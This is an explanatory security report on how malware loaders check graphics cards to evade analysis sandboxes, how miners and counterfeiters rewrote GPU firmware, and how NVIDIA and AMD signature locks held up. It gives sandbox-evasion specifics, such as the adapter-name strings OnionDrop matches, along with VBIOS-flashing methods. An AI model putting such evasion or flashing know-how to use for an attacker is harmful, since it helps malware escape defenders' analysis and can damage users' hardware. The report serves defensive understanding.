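The name test is unreliable too. The kernel rejects only device names shorter than ten characters. Arctic Wolf suggested that virtual machines tend to have short device names and gave "VMware SVGA" as an example, counting ten characters. It has eleven, including the space, and would pass on either count. A real card can fail the test, since "Tesla T4", an NVIDIA server GPU, has only eight characters. The need for a working OpenCL driver probably excluded more sandboxes than the name length did.

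Arctic Wolf also thought the check might mean the attackers were interested in people with particular hardware, such as gamers and cryptocurrency miners. The check is poor evidence for this, because Intel's integrated graphics, found in ordinary office laptops, support OpenCL and have names well over ten characters long. The choice of GitHub Desktop as bait is much better evidence of whom the attackers were targeting.

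The GPU plays no part in the attack after it supplies the key. A script then asks the user for administrator rights, sets Microsoft Defender to ignore several folders, and downloads more malware. It also creates a scheduled task called WinSvcUpd, which runs the script again at each logon. Mac users who reached the attackers' site instead received a password stealer called AMOS, for which Arctic Wolf described no GPU check.

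### OnionDrop

OnionDrop, a loader that Cyderes (2026) analysed in June, checks the graphics card without running any code on it. Cyderes found more than 645 different samples of its main file, the first from 28 February 2026 and the latest from 20 May. The malware they installed varied, and included the password stealers Vidar and CGrabber.

The victim receives a ZIP archive containing a genuine program signed by Adobe and two malicious library files. The Adobe program loads one library because it has the same name as a library the program expects, and that library loads the other. The archive also contains about 100 MB of random data, which Cyderes thought was there to inflate its size, as the junk files did in GPUGate.

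Before unpacking anything, OnionDrop uses a standard Windows function to get the name of the display adapter. It continues only if the name contains at least one of eight strings: Intel, Arc, AMD, Radeon, GeForce, GTX, RTX or Quadro. It then goes through four stages of decoding, decompression and decryption, all of which Cyderes describes as ordinary CPU code.

*A New Malware Loader Checks Your Graphics Card Before It Attacks* (2026) calls this step "GPU fingerprinting". It is a simple text search, but it filters better than GPUGate's character count. OnionDrop would stop on a virtual machine that reported the name "VMware SVGA", which contains none of the eight strings. The list also omits "NVIDIA", so a machine whose only adapter was called "NVIDIA H100" would fail the check too, although few people are likely to open email attachments on such a machine.

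### How well do these checks work against sandboxes?

All three checks exploit the fact that security companies test very large numbers of files and cannot cheaply give every virtual machine a graphics card. The checks also reduce the number of potential victims. Arctic Wolf pointed out that criminals who want money usually try to make their malware run on as many computers as possible, whereas GPUGate was designed not to run on some. GPUGate may have lost few victims this way, because a developer's computer almost always has a graphics driver.

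A sandbox operator can respond to each check, though some take more work than others. OnionDrop needs only a plausible adapter name, which a virtual machine can report without having the card. Armoury and GPUGate need OpenCL to work, so the operator has to provide a real GPU or a software substitute. Arctic Wolf expected the OpenCL requirement to push analysts towards specialised equipment. Such equipment may not always be necessary, since Zscaler reported that its own cloud sandbox detected CoffeeLoader and its variants. Zscaler has an interest in promoting its product, but its report indicates that the OpenCL step did not defeat every automated system.

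Malware can also attract attention by not running. In *When Malware Does Math*, Hacioglu (2026) describes malware that stays dormant when it detects a sandbox, and recommends treating inactivity as a possible sign of evasion. An installer that looks up the graphics device and immediately quits gives an analyst reason to examine it more closely, even though its payload never ran.

Armoury and GPUGate return after a reboot because of files and scheduled tasks on the Windows disk. Cyderes found OnionDrop in files on the disk and in the main memory of a Windows process. None of the three analyses describes a change to the graphics card's firmware. Moving the card from an infected computer to another machine would not transfer the infection.

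### Illicit mining

Illicit miners use the GPU only for its speed, so they have to hide the work itself. A brief XOR leaves almost no trace in a GPU's workload, but mining keeps the card busy for hours or days. An administrator who checks a monitoring tool may see a heavy load on a card that should be idle, so the miner's operator has a reason to falsify the readings.

The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that attackers in a late 2026 campaign got into Linux machines through an exposed job agent in Ray, software that distributes computing work, including AI training, across many machines. They installed miners, a rootkit and, to hide the GPU activity, an altered copy of NVML, the NVIDIA library that monitoring programs use to read figures such as GPU load and temperature.

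SANSAR's operators altered software on the host to hide what the GPU was doing, whereas Team Jellyfish wanted to use the GPU to hide malware from host software. NVML is a library file that comes with the driver, so replacing it requires no change to the card's firmware, and a clean installation of the operating system and driver would remove the altered copy.

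## Why did cryptocurrency miners rewrite the video BIOS?

For years, many cryptocurrency miners altered the firmware in their own graphics cards' flash to make the cards' memory faster. Unlike SANSAR's operators, who mined on other people's cards, they had no need to hide the load. They wanted faster memory mainly to mine Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, because its mining function ran only as fast as a card could read its own VRAM.

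### How Ethash made memory the limit

Until September 2022, computers on the Ethereum network competed to add each new block of transactions to a shared ledger. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) explains that they competed by guessing. A miner's computer combined a guessed number with data from the block, hashed the result, and won a reward if the hash was low enough. Nobody knew a better method than trying one guess after another, so a miner's income depended on the number of hashes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

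Bitcoin's hash function requires little except arithmetic, so companies built chips, called ASICs, that did only that arithmetic. GPUs could not compete with them. Ethereum's designers wanted people to be able to mine on ordinary hardware, so they chose a function, Ethash, that makes memory reads the bottleneck. *Mining algorithms*, a page on Ethereum's website, argues that because the industry had already spent billions of dollars improving memory, a specialist would struggle to build anything much better. Ethash only delayed ASICs. The manufacturer Bitmain released one for it in 2018, according to *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021).

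Ethash uses a table of random-looking data. The Ethereum Foundation's specification sets the table's initial size at about 1 GB and increases it by about 8 MB roughly every five days. The table is far too big for the fast caches inside a GPU, so the card keeps it in VRAM.

To test one guess, the card hashes it with the block data, and the result determines where in the table to read first. The card reads 128 bytes from there and mixes them into a running value, which determines where to read next. After 64 reads, a last hash gives the answer. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel* points out that the card cannot start a read until the previous one has finished, which makes a single guess slow. Working on a large batch of guesses at once solves this, because some can read while others wait. With enough guesses in progress, the card's speed is limited only by the rate at which VRAM delivers data.

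That rate sets a ceiling. Each hash reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. The 8 GB version of AMD's Radeon RX 480, a popular mining card from 2016, can read at most 256 GB per second from its VRAM:

256,000,000,000 ÷ 8,192 = 31,250,000 hashes per second, or about 31 MH/s

A faster processor on the same card would not raise this figure. In tests reported in Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)* (2021), NVIDIA's RTX 3070 and RTX 3060 Ti both managed close to 52 MH/s before tuning, although the 3070 has a faster processor and the same memory. Three AMD cards with different processors and identical memory all reached about 65 MH/s after tuning.

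Some cards hit another limit first. On AMD's older R9 390, faster memory made no difference because the processor was the slower part. NVIDIA's Pascal cards lost speed as the table grew. In a reply in *Blockchain drivers*, a thread on its developer forum, NVIDIA attributed this to the on-chip store of recently used memory addresses, which could no longer cover the whole table.

### What the miners changed

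Unmodified cards mined more slowly than they could. Users of the mining program Kryptex posted hash rates from before and after they modified their cards. The RX 480 in *Radeon (TM) RX 480 Graphics* (Manap, 2021) went from 24.95 to 30.05 MH/s, and the RX 580 in *ASRock Radeon RX 580 Phantom Gaming 8 GB* (Snoopy, 2021) went from 27.4 to 32.39 MH/s.

The second result is above 31 MH/s because both owners also ran their memory faster than the standard 2,000 MHz, which raises the ceiling to about 32.0 MH/s for the RX 480 and 32.8 MH/s for the RX 580. The RX 480 therefore rose from 80% of its original ceiling to 94% of the new one, and the RX 580 from 88% to 99%. The 99% figure looks a little too high, since memory chips have to pause regularly to refresh their contents.

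A gain of 5 MH/s per card adds up when a machine has several cards, and McDonald found that most of the network's computing power came from machines with about six GPUs. If six cards each gained as much as Manap's, they would together produce another 30.6 MH/s, as much as a seventh card, for an evening's work at most.

The most valuable change was to the memory timings, which set how long the card waits between steps in accessing memory. A memory chip stores data in rows grouped into banks. To read from a row, the card has to open it and wait, and it has to close that row before opening another in the same bank. Ethash reads each 128 bytes from an unpredictable location, so almost every read opens a new row, and the memory delivers less data when these waits delay it. Raising the clock speed increases the memory's maximum data rate, and shortening the waits brings the actual rate closer to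 that maximum.

The VBIOS contains a table of these waits, counted in clock cycles, with a separate set for each range of memory speeds. Manufacturers allow more cycles in the faster ranges to avoid errors, so a card can become slower just after it enters a new range. As an invented example, suppose a wait is 40 cycles at 1,750 MHz and 45 cycles at 1,760 MHz, in the next range. The wait would then grow from 22.9 to 25.6 billionths of a second. In a real case, from Tom's Hardware's *Which GPU Is Best for Mining Ethereum?*, an RX 470 with its original VBIOS began to lose speed at 1,775 MHz.

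Miners avoided the drop by copying the shorter delays from a slower memory-clock range into the faster ranges. In the master's thesis *Cryptonight GPU Mining Efficiency*, Tuzi (2018) measured the effect on an RX 470 mining Monero instead of Ethereum. The hash rate fell sharply just above 1,750 MHz with the original table, but with the altered table it kept rising, from 612 hashes per second at 1,650 MHz to 724 at 2,000 MHz. Tuzi then held the memory at 1,650 MHz and varied only the minimum delay between opening rows in two different banks. The longest factory setting gave 545 hashes per second and the shortest gave 705. Monero's hash function at the time, Cryptonight, also depended on memory but read it in a different pattern, so the same edits would not necessarily have given Ethereum miners the same percentage gains.

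For Ethereum, the effect of the modified VBIOS is hard to separate from that of other changes, because Manap and Snoopy altered clock speeds and voltages at the same time. Tom's Hardware compared original and modified versions on the same Radeon cards and reported only a slight improvement from the VBIOS, with a slight rise in power use. In 2021 it tuned similar cards without rewriting their firmware and got about 10% below the best published rates. That is a reasonable rough estimate of what rewriting added by then, although it compares different people's cards.

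According to Kryptex's guide, miners could also edit clock speeds, voltages, and limits on power and temperature. Most miners wanted to save electricity. Because memory was the bottleneck, they could slow the processor down and lower its voltage without losing much mining speed. Manap set the voltage to 900 millivolts and reported a total of 67 to 70 watts for the GPU. The true figure was probably higher because, according to McDonald, the power a card reports may be 15% too low.

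### Why AMD's Polaris cards?

The RX 470, 480, 570 and 580, which all use AMD's Polaris chips, were very common in mining. McDonald cites figures from HiveOS, a monitoring system for miners, showing that 45% of the GPUs it counted on 15 November 2021 were AMD's. A third of those were the 8 GB RX 580, so a card that had been on sale for more than four years made up about one in seven of all the GPUs counted.

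Polaris cards were also easy to modify. Hobbyists had worked out the format of the timing tables, partly by reading AMD's Linux driver source code, and built a free editor. A miner saved a copy of the card's VBIOS to a file, changed the values in the editor and wrote the file back to the flash chip. Early users had to copy each set of timings by hand, but by the time Tom's Hardware ran its first tests, it could do this with a single button.

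The card started with the altered VBIOS and displayed a picture, so it was not enforcing a signature over the altered settings. NVIDIA had already begun to require signed firmware, which made its cards much less attractive to miners who wanted to modify the VBIOS.

TechPowerUp (2016) reported in December that a new version of AMD's Windows driver would not load if it detected a modified VBIOS. Windows then fell back on a basic display driver without 3D acceleration. Miners altered the driver to remove the check, and Tom's Hardware's testers had to do the same before their modified cards would work. AMD later released a driver intended for mining.

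The check provided little security because it ran on the host's CPU after the card had already started with the altered firmware, and anyone with administrator rights could disable it. It did at least clearly warn the owner that the firmware had changed. Miners who removed it would not have been alerted if someone else had later altered the VBIOS again.

Some manufacturers adopted the miners' methods. Sapphire sold an RX 470 for mining with memory timings it had already tuned, and Tom's Hardware found that editing them further was mostly useless. Tuzi wrote that manufacturers had also incorporated some of the modified firmware published by a hobbyist known as The Stilt.

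### Failed cards and resold cards

The clearest danger was that a bad write or unworkable settings could keep the card from starting. Tuzi recommended cards with a second VBIOS chip and a switch for choosing between the two, because the owner could start the card from the good copy after a failed experiment. The owner of a card with only one chip can sometimes recover by starting the computer on another graphics adapter and writing the original file back, although Tuzi wrote that the same mistake would leave such a card unusable.

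A card could also start normally and then make errors. In *So I have a mining rig with 3 GPUs*, a thread on a British overclocking forum, a miner with a modified RX 480 and RX 580 reported large numbers of memory errors after raising the memory speed by only 20 MHz. The cards did not crash. A miner can put up with occasional errors, because a wrong hash wastes only one guess among millions, but an error during a game may spoil the picture or stop the program. Tom's Hardware's modified cards mined without trouble at a lower memory voltage, but it had to raise the voltage before they would run 3D graphics reliably.

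Continuous use also wore out hardware. Tuzi said many components burned out or were damaged during his project, and Tom's Hardware warned in 2021 that constant mining could destroy a card's fans and power circuits. Neither blamed these failures on the VBIOS alone. Heat, poor cables and manufacturing defects can all damage a card, with or without modified firmware.

Some people who had promoted the practice later gave it up. *advanced tonga bios editing* (nerdralph, 2016) offered modified VBIOS files for an older AMD card, the R9 380. In September 2021, nerdralph added a note that no longer recommended the method, because changing the settings while the computer was running was much safer. Such changes disappear at the next restart. By then AMD's driver also let users choose between several levels of memory timing, so there was less reason to rewrite the VBIOS.

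Changes to the flash lasted until someone reversed them, and some owners sold their cards without doing so. In *msi armor oc rx580 4gb clockspeed vbios issue*, a thread on TechPowerUp's forum, the buyer of a used RX 580 found its clock speeds were wrong and asked the seller whether anyone had modified the VBIOS for mining. The seller did not understand the question and said the card had been used for graphic design. The buyer wrote a different VBIOS to the card, which then reported the right speeds and ran stably.

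The buyer suspected the card had once belonged to a miner but could not confirm it. If so, the altered firmware had survived at least two changes of owner, and the second owner had known nothing about it. A malicious change that left the clock speeds unchanged would have been harder to notice.

### Counterfeit cards

Miners modified their own cards, but counterfeiters have modified VBIOSes to deceive buyers. They take an old, cheap card and change its firmware so that the computer identifies it as a newer, more expensive model.

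bit-tech's *Fake Nvidia GTX 660 boards appear in Germany* describes a batch that reached customers through an established supplier. Software identified the cards as GTX 660s, but they scored less than a quarter of a real GTX 660's result in a standard graphics test. The supplier, Kosatec, said it had bought them in good faith from the manufacturer Point of View. Point of View denied any involvement, and the serial numbers it received did not match any of its products. A buyer who chose a reputable shop could therefore still have received a card with altered firmware.

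Hackaday's *Fake Graphics Cards And How To Fix Them* describes a cruder fake, a card that cost $48 on the shopping site Wish and identified itself as a GTX 1050 Ti. It did not work properly with NVIDIA's drivers and repeatedly crashed Windows.

The trade in counterfeit cards was large enough for TechPowerUp to add a test for them to GPU-Z, its free program for identifying graphics cards. Gizmodo Australia reproduced the change list for the October 2018 version, which names 14 old NVIDIA chips that counterfeiters had passed off as better ones. The program puts "FAKE" before the model name when the reported model does not match the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards*, sellers offered most of these cards in China, and some reached Western buyers through eBay.

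Heise's *Almost perfect forgery* describes a more recent fake that relied on altered hardware. The forger had changed the markings on the GPU of a supposed RTX 4090 to those of the correct chip, and had sanded down and relabelled the memory. Small components around the GPU showed that it came from the previous generation. Stricter firmware checks may be one reason for this effort, although a forger who only wants a card to pass a quick visual inspection does not need to modify the firmware.

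### Did attackers use the same access?

For several years, anyone with administrator rights on a computer with a Polaris card could rewrite the card's VBIOS using free tools and public instructions. There were probably millions of these cards. McDonald quotes an estimate of 643 million MH/s for the whole Ethereum network on 20 May 2021, which is equivalent to about 21 million RX 580s at 30 MH/s each. The real number of mining GPUs was lower, because many were faster and some miners used ASICs. Only some of those GPUs were Polaris cards, but gamers owned Polaris cards too.

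Many miners also created an easy route for attackers by downloading ready-made VBIOS files from strangers and installing them with administrator rights. A reader of nerdralph's page asked whether it was safe to put the author's file on a card with a different make of memory. The answer was that modifying the card's own VBIOS was safest. Both the question and the answer were about whether the card would still work, and neither mentioned that the file might contain hostile code.

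None of these accounts of miners, used cards and counterfeits describes malware that rewrote a VBIOS, nor do the published analyses of Armoury, GPUGate and OnionDrop. The criminals who altered VBIOSes were counterfeiters, who did it to sell old cards at a higher price. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such malware existed, because miners and buyers were checking hash rates and clock speeds, and a malicious addition to the option ROM need not have affected either.

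Attackers might also have ignored the opportunity for good reasons. Someone who already has administrator rights can use a scheduled task to keep malware running after a reboot, as CoffeeLoader does, without needing a different file for each model of card or risking a blank screen that would alert the owner. Miners had shown that Polaris cards would accept altered settings, but they had only changed numbers in tables. An attacker would have had to add working code, which takes much more skill.

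The main reason for rewriting VBIOSes disappeared on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake, in which people secure the network by depositing currency. *Dagger-Hashimoto*, the Ethereum website's page on the forerunner of Ethash, records that mining stopped completely that day. The change did not affect the cards themselves, so an RX 580 that a miner modified in 2017 still has the altered VBIOS, whoever owns it now, unless someone has since overwritten it.

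## How did vendors lock the video BIOS, and have the locks held?

While miners were editing the VBIOSes of AMD's Polaris cards, NVIDIA's chips were starting to reject firmware that the company had not signed. NVIDIA presented this as a way to stop fraudsters from modifying slower cards to look like its new Maxwell models, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA gives Nouveau the boot again* (2015). HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* credits the change with eliminating the great majority of fakes. Counterfeiters could still use older chips without the check, and the 14 chips that GPU-Z began flagging in 2018 were all old.

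### When did NVIDIA's lock begin?

Some sources date the lock to Maxwell, the generation used in the GTX 900 series, and others to its successor Pascal, used in the GTX 10 series. HotHardware and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) both give Maxwell. But TechPowerUp editor btarunr had written earlier, in *Patched NVFlash Allows RTX 20-series FE Cards to be Flashed*, that signatures had blocked modified VBIOSes since Pascal.

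The dates probably belong to two different restrictions. In September 2014, the NVIDIA engineer Ritger told the developers of Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA cards, that some functions of Maxwell chips would be available only to NVIDIA-signed firmware running on the chips' control processors, called Falcons. He said in the same document, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (2014), that the list of restricted functions was short but would probably grow. His colleague Courbot later wrote in the notes to a Linux patch that essential Falcons needed signed firmware from the second generation of Maxwell chips (GM200) onward. Both engineers were describing firmware that a driver loads onto the Falcons, and neither mentioned the clock speeds and voltages stored in the VBIOS.

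Hobbyists continued to edit those settings on Maxwell cards. In the comments under TechPowerUp's 2023 report, one reader recalled modifying the VBIOS of a GTX 980 Ti, and another recalled storing an overclock in the VBIOS of the same model. In *(omg)vflash*, Deleted member 218758 (2023), who created a later flashing tool, thanked two other hobbyists for their work on modifying Maxwell cards. These are only recollections, but they agree with each other and with btarunr's date. Most likely, NVIDIA began requiring signed Falcon firmware with Maxwell and extended the signature to VBIOS settings with Pascal.

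### What does an NVIDIA card verify?

The best public description covers NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The Linux kernel documentation page *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes a program called FWSEC, which NVIDIA stores in the VBIOS with one or more RSA signatures, each 384 bytes (3,072 bits) long.

FWSEC is the secure firmware that the GSP runs when the card comes out of reset, and it verifies the other firmware in the flash before loading it. After the operating system starts, the driver reads FWSEC from the VBIOS and has a Falcon run it again. During this second run, FWSEC reserves a region of VRAM for power-management data and restricts access to code at the highest privilege level.

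An attacker could control the driver by this point, so the Falcon does not rely on it. According to Linux kernel documentation, the Falcon copies the program into its own internal memory, and its boot ROM then verifies the signature. If an attacker used the driver to supply an altered FWSEC, the boot ROM would reject it. The boot ROM checks the copy that the Falcon is about to run, so changing the original in flash after the check would have no effect.

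This documentation describes the control processors' firmware but does not explain whether a signature also covers the option ROM or the tables of settings that miners used to edit. The evidence for those comes from people who have tried to change them. Before NVIDIA's flashing program writes a new VBIOS, it has a Falcon verify the image. In logs that users posted in Deleted member 218758's *(omg)vflash* thread, the Falcon reported that the signature on an edited VBIOS was wrong and did not write it. The card kept its old VBIOS and continued to work.

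Someone who connects a programming device directly to the flash chip can avoid that check, but the card may still reject the modified BIOS when it starts. The consequences seem fairly mild on Pascal cards. Deleted member 218758 wrote that a Pascal card with altered bytes in a signed area reports itself as unsigned, and the driver then won't use it. Windows shows this as Code 43, a general message that a device has reported a problem. The same member wrote that NVIDIA closed this gap on newer cards.

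A modder's experience with Turing, the RTX 20 generation, is consistent with that. In the forum thread *Turing GPU using Certificate 2.0 Question*, the modder removed the certificate check from the flashing program to find out whether a card would start without a valid certificate. By the end of the thread, the modder had deleted the tool because it had only made GPUs unusable. The cards may have been enforcing the signature at start-up, but the modder posted no logs that would rule out a faulty write.

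The creator of OMGVflash reported that changing one letter of the start-up message on a GTX 1080 Ti, a Pascal card, produced Code 43 but left the card otherwise working. That message is normally part of the option ROM, which runs before Windows loads any driver. If a Pascal card will start with an altered option ROM, the driver's refusal comes too late to protect the host from malware there. But the creator changed only text and did not try to add code.

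### What did signing cost Nouveau?

NVIDIA's signature requirement also affected people who weren't interested in fraud or overclocking. Nouveau's developers had built their driver largely by reverse-engineering NVIDIA's hardware, and had written their own firmware for some of its control processors. That firmware couldn't get the access it needed on second-generation Maxwell chips because it lacked NVIDIA's signature.

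Dave Airlie, one of the developers, looked for a way to switch the GPU between different programs' graphics work without signed firmware. Softpedia's *Nvidia in Hot Linux Water Again as It Blocks Access* quotes his complaint that the restrictions went "beyond what'd be necessary to protect the host from malicious firmware". He accepted that some protection of this kind could be justified.

The developers therefore had to wait for NVIDIA to supply firmware. Ritger had said in 2014 that the company wanted to let Nouveau distribute it, but warned that new versions might not work with older drivers, because NVIDIA's engineers changed the firmware and their own driver together. NVIDIA supplied the GTX 900 firmware in time for developers to plan support in Linux 4.6, which came out in May 2016, about 20 months after the first cards went on sale. Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In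 Linux-Firmware Git* reported that the firmware made 3D acceleration possible but that reclocking was still missing.

Reclocking means changing a card's clock speeds while it runs. NVIDIA cards generally start at low speeds and depend on the driver to raise them, so a card without reclocking may perform far below its capability. Nouveau could already reclock many older cards. In a September 2016 talk, Herbst (2016) listed fan control as working up to the first generation of Maxwell, and explained that the second generation needed signed firmware for the power-management unit. Without fan control, reclocking was risky even where it was technically possible, because a faster card produces more heat. Nouveau's power-management notes tell anyone reclocking a second-generation Maxwell card to use a fan that the GPU does not control.

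Pascal owners had the same problem. In *Nouveau Status update*, Herbst and Peres (2017) said that NVIDIA had released graphics firmware for most Pascal chips a year after launch and still had not released the power-management firmware. They also said that they could no longer reverse-engineer the VBIOS, that their main contact had left NVIDIA, and that the company had not answered their most important requests.

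Reclocking under Nouveau improved with Turing, because the GSP firmware that NVIDIA supplies for those cards changes the clock speeds itself. Nouveau's status page lists automatic reclocking for Turing and everything newer, but gives "little hope" for second-generation Maxwell, Pascal and Volta. Reclocking support is therefore worse for cards from about 2014 to 2018 than for older or newer ones.

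Nouveau's long wait is also evidence that the lock on Falcon firmware is hard to get around. Its developers knew the hardware very well and had a strong reason to run their own firmware on it. This evidence is not conclusive, because a project that distributes its code through Linux would probably not have adopted a method that depended on a security flaw or a stolen key.

### How did AMD lock its cards?

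AMD's 2016 check ran in the Windows driver, where miners could remove it. With Vega, released in 2017, AMD moved verification into the GPU, where a security processor checks firmware before the other control processors run it. Owners who edited a Vega VBIOS as they had edited Polaris ones found that the card no longer worked properly. AMD has published little about which parts of the VBIOS the signature covers, so most of what outsiders know comes from these failed edits.

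AMD still let owners change many of the settings. The VBIOS contains a PowerPlay table, which lists clock speeds, voltages, fan settings and power limits. The Windows driver reads this table when it starts, but on Vega and the next few generations it used a replacement table from the Windows registry if it found one. The Linux driver also let an administrator supply a different table. Hobbyists wrote editors for these replacements, including MorePowerTool.

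A replacement table is stored on the host's disk and contains only numbers that the driver and the card's power-management firmware use. Owners could therefore make many of the changes miners had wanted without AMD having to accept altered code in the flash. AMD became stricter with the RX 7000 series, whose firmware enforces its own limits on several of these settings.

Owners could also cross-flash some cards. Many people with a Radeon RX Vega 56 installed the signed VBIOS of the more expensive Vega 64, which ran the memory at a higher voltage and allowed a higher power limit. The signature was valid because AMD had signed the image, though for a different model.

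### What did the 2023 flashing tools bypass?

In August 2023, two hobbyists independently released OMGVflash and NVflashk, modified copies of NVIDIA's flashing program. TechPowerUp reported that they had broken the signature lock, allowing owners to install edited VBIOSes on cards up to the RTX 20 series and cross-flash cards as recent as the RTX 4090. HotHardware repeated the claim, quoting TechPowerUp.

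In *nvflashk* (2023), a developer using the name Kefi explained that NVIDIA's program checks whether the new VBIOS and the card have matching identification numbers for the GPU chip, the circuit board and the combination of the two. Kefi found that NVIDIA had left a way to override mismatches in the program, and made it available to everyone. Kefi did not claim to bypass signature checks and did not believe the tool could install modified VBIOSes.

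It worked well for cross-flashing. Kefi installed the VBIOS from NVIDIA's Founders Edition RTX 4090 on an ASUS RTX 4090. Another user installed the VBIOS from an ASUS model with a 450-watt limit on an MSI RTX 3080 with a 350-watt limit. btarunr had already reported on a patched flashing program that allowed cross-flashing on RTX 20 cards, so this was less new than the headlines suggested.

OMGVflash's creator, Veii, described its abilities inconsistently. The first post in the thread said edited images would work if their checksums were correct. Further down, Deleted member 218758 wrote that the tool "can not flash random files that the average joe made" and that the VBIOS and Falcon handled the certificate checks on the card. The tool removed checks on the vendor, board and version, including a lock against installing older releases, but Falcon still controlled whether the image was written.

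The clearest test came from the owner of a GTX 1070 Ti, a Pascal card, who edited the start-up message in three ways: swapping two letters, changing one letter, and changing one letter and then repairing the checksum. A checksum is a total calculated from the bytes in a file, and it mainly catches accidental damage. Swapping the two letters left this checksum unchanged because the order of the bytes doesn't affect their sum, but the Falcon still reported a bad signature. All three attempts failed, as did a later one in which the owner got past one error message but then got another.

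The 1070 Ti also rejected an unmodified VBIOS from the closely related GTX 1070, because the image did not list the right chip. The owner of a P106-100, a mining card, got the same result with a VBIOS from a GTX 1060. OMGVflash was supposed to ignore differences between chips, so the rejections must have come from the Falcon, not the flashing program.

One owner of a GTX 1050 Ti did manage to install an edited image. The owner changed two bytes, flashed the result with NVIDIA's ordinary flashing program, restarted the computer and read the VBIOS back to confirm the change. According to the owner, the signature did not cover those bytes, so the experiment did not break it, but the result indicates that NVIDIA left parts of the Pascal VBIOS unprotected. The owner didn't test whether code placed in those parts would run.

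The locks on newer cards were at least as strict. An RTX 3080 owner replaced the UEFI display driver in the card's VBIOS with a newer version, but flashing failed with an error that the image was invalid. An RTX 3090 owner reported the same problem. TechPowerUp had not claimed that edited images would work on these cards, and the error message does not show whether the flashing program or the card rejected them.

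The table summarises how the main checks fared.

| Check | Where it runs | What users found in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, board and version match the card | Flashing program on the host | Bypassed on many cards, up to the RTX 4090 |
| VBIOS lists the right chip | Falcon | Refused mismatched images on two Pascal cards |
| Signature is valid | Falcon | Refused edited images on a GTX 1070 Ti; OMGVflash's creator reported getting one onto a GTX 1080 Ti |
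| Card reports itself as properly signed | Driver on the host | Rejected that GTX 1080 Ti with Code 43 |

TechPowerUp's later coverage contradicts its headline. The RTX 20 series was the newest generation whose signature check the 2023 tools had supposedly defeated. But TechPowerUp wrote in an article on NVStrapsReBAR that signature checks made modifying the VBIOS impossible for most people. NVStrapsReBAR adds a missing memory feature to RTX 20 cards by changing the motherboard's firmware instead.

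### Why is cross-flashing a smaller breach?

A cross-flashed card still runs only code that NVIDIA signed. An attacker with a tool like NVflashk can choose among the VBIOSes NVIDIA has approved, but cannot add an instruction to any of them without invalidating the signature.

Cross-flashing can still do damage because models differ in their power circuits, fans and display connectors. Users of the 2023 tools reported malfunctioning fans and display outputs that stopped working. One RTX 3080 owner found that a monitoring program no longer showed the card's power use. A reader of TechPowerUp's report said two cards failed soon after they were flashed with a VBIOS meant for extreme overclocking on another model. An intruder with administrator rights could use the same method to sabotage a card.

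More seriously, an attacker could install an old signed release with a security flaw and exploit it to run other code. Version checks exist partly to prevent this, but OMGVflash removed those in the flashing program. Its users wanted older releases to get higher voltages or avoid newer restrictions, and none described a release with such a flaw.

Like the VBIOS files that miners had shared, the tools could have carried malware onto the host. TechPowerUp examined the code of both tools and found none. An earlier offer to unlock NVIDIA cards did involve malware.

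### How did NVIDIA's mining limiter fail?

In February 2021, when miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. That May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to most other new RTX 30 cards under the name Lite Hash Rate (LHR). Halving the mining speed of an RTX 3070 would cut it from 52 MH/s to 26.

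NVIDIA said that changing the driver would not be enough to remove the limiter, because a secure handshake between the driver, the VBIOS and the chip enforced it. Editing the VBIOS would invalidate its signature, and an edited driver would presumably fail the handshake.

NVIDIA then removed the limit by mistake. In March 2021 it released a test driver, version 470.05, that let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed in some configurations. NVIDIA said the driver included code meant for internal development and withdrew the driver, but miners had already saved copies. The handshake offered no protection because the driver was genuine NVIDIA software. The company later sold revised RTX 3060 cards that would not work with it.

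Developers of mining software found other ways around the limit. The limiter could detect Ethash only from the way it used the card, so developers could experiment with that workload until the limiter reacted less. In August 2021, the mining program NBMiner reached about 70% of full speed, which on the example RTX 3070 would be about 36 MH/s. Other programs used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most LHR cards, and NBMiner soon did the same. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

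These programs ran on cards with their original VBIOSes, so their success was not evidence that anyone had broken the signature. The weakness was in how reliably the limiter distinguished mining from other work, which a signature does not improve.

Criminals exploited miners' impatience in the meantime. In February 2022, someone advertised a program called LHR v2 Unlocker, which was supposed to remove the limit by modifying the driver and the VBIOS. People who examined the installer found that it ran malicious scripts on Windows and did nothing to the limiter. The criminals did not have to get past the card's signature check, because miners who believed the advertisement would run the installer themselves.

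### Did the Lapsus$ breach expose firmware keys?

A group called Lapsus$ also tried to extort NVIDIA over the limiter that month. It broke into the company's network, claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data, and demanded that NVIDIA remove LHR from its cards. It later demanded that NVIDIA make its drivers open source. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' passwords and confidential company information and had begun to publish it.

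The published files included two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates and their private keys. Windows uses these certificates to check who made a program or driver. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates for compatibility. Within days, researchers found malware carrying NVIDIA's signature, including the password-stealing tool Mimikatz and copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network security that criminals often misuse.

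A stolen driver certificate could help with some earlier GPU attacks. McAfee Labs had listed Windows' signed-driver rule as an obstacle to GPU malware that needs kernel access. An attacker who could sign a driver as NVIDIA might have got past that rule, at least until Microsoft or the computer's administrator blocked the certificates.

The certificates would not have helped anyone sign a VBIOS. Windows checks drivers against certificates it trusts, while a Falcon's boot ROM checks firmware against a separate NVIDIA firmware key. There has been no confirmed report that the stolen data included the private half of a firmware key.

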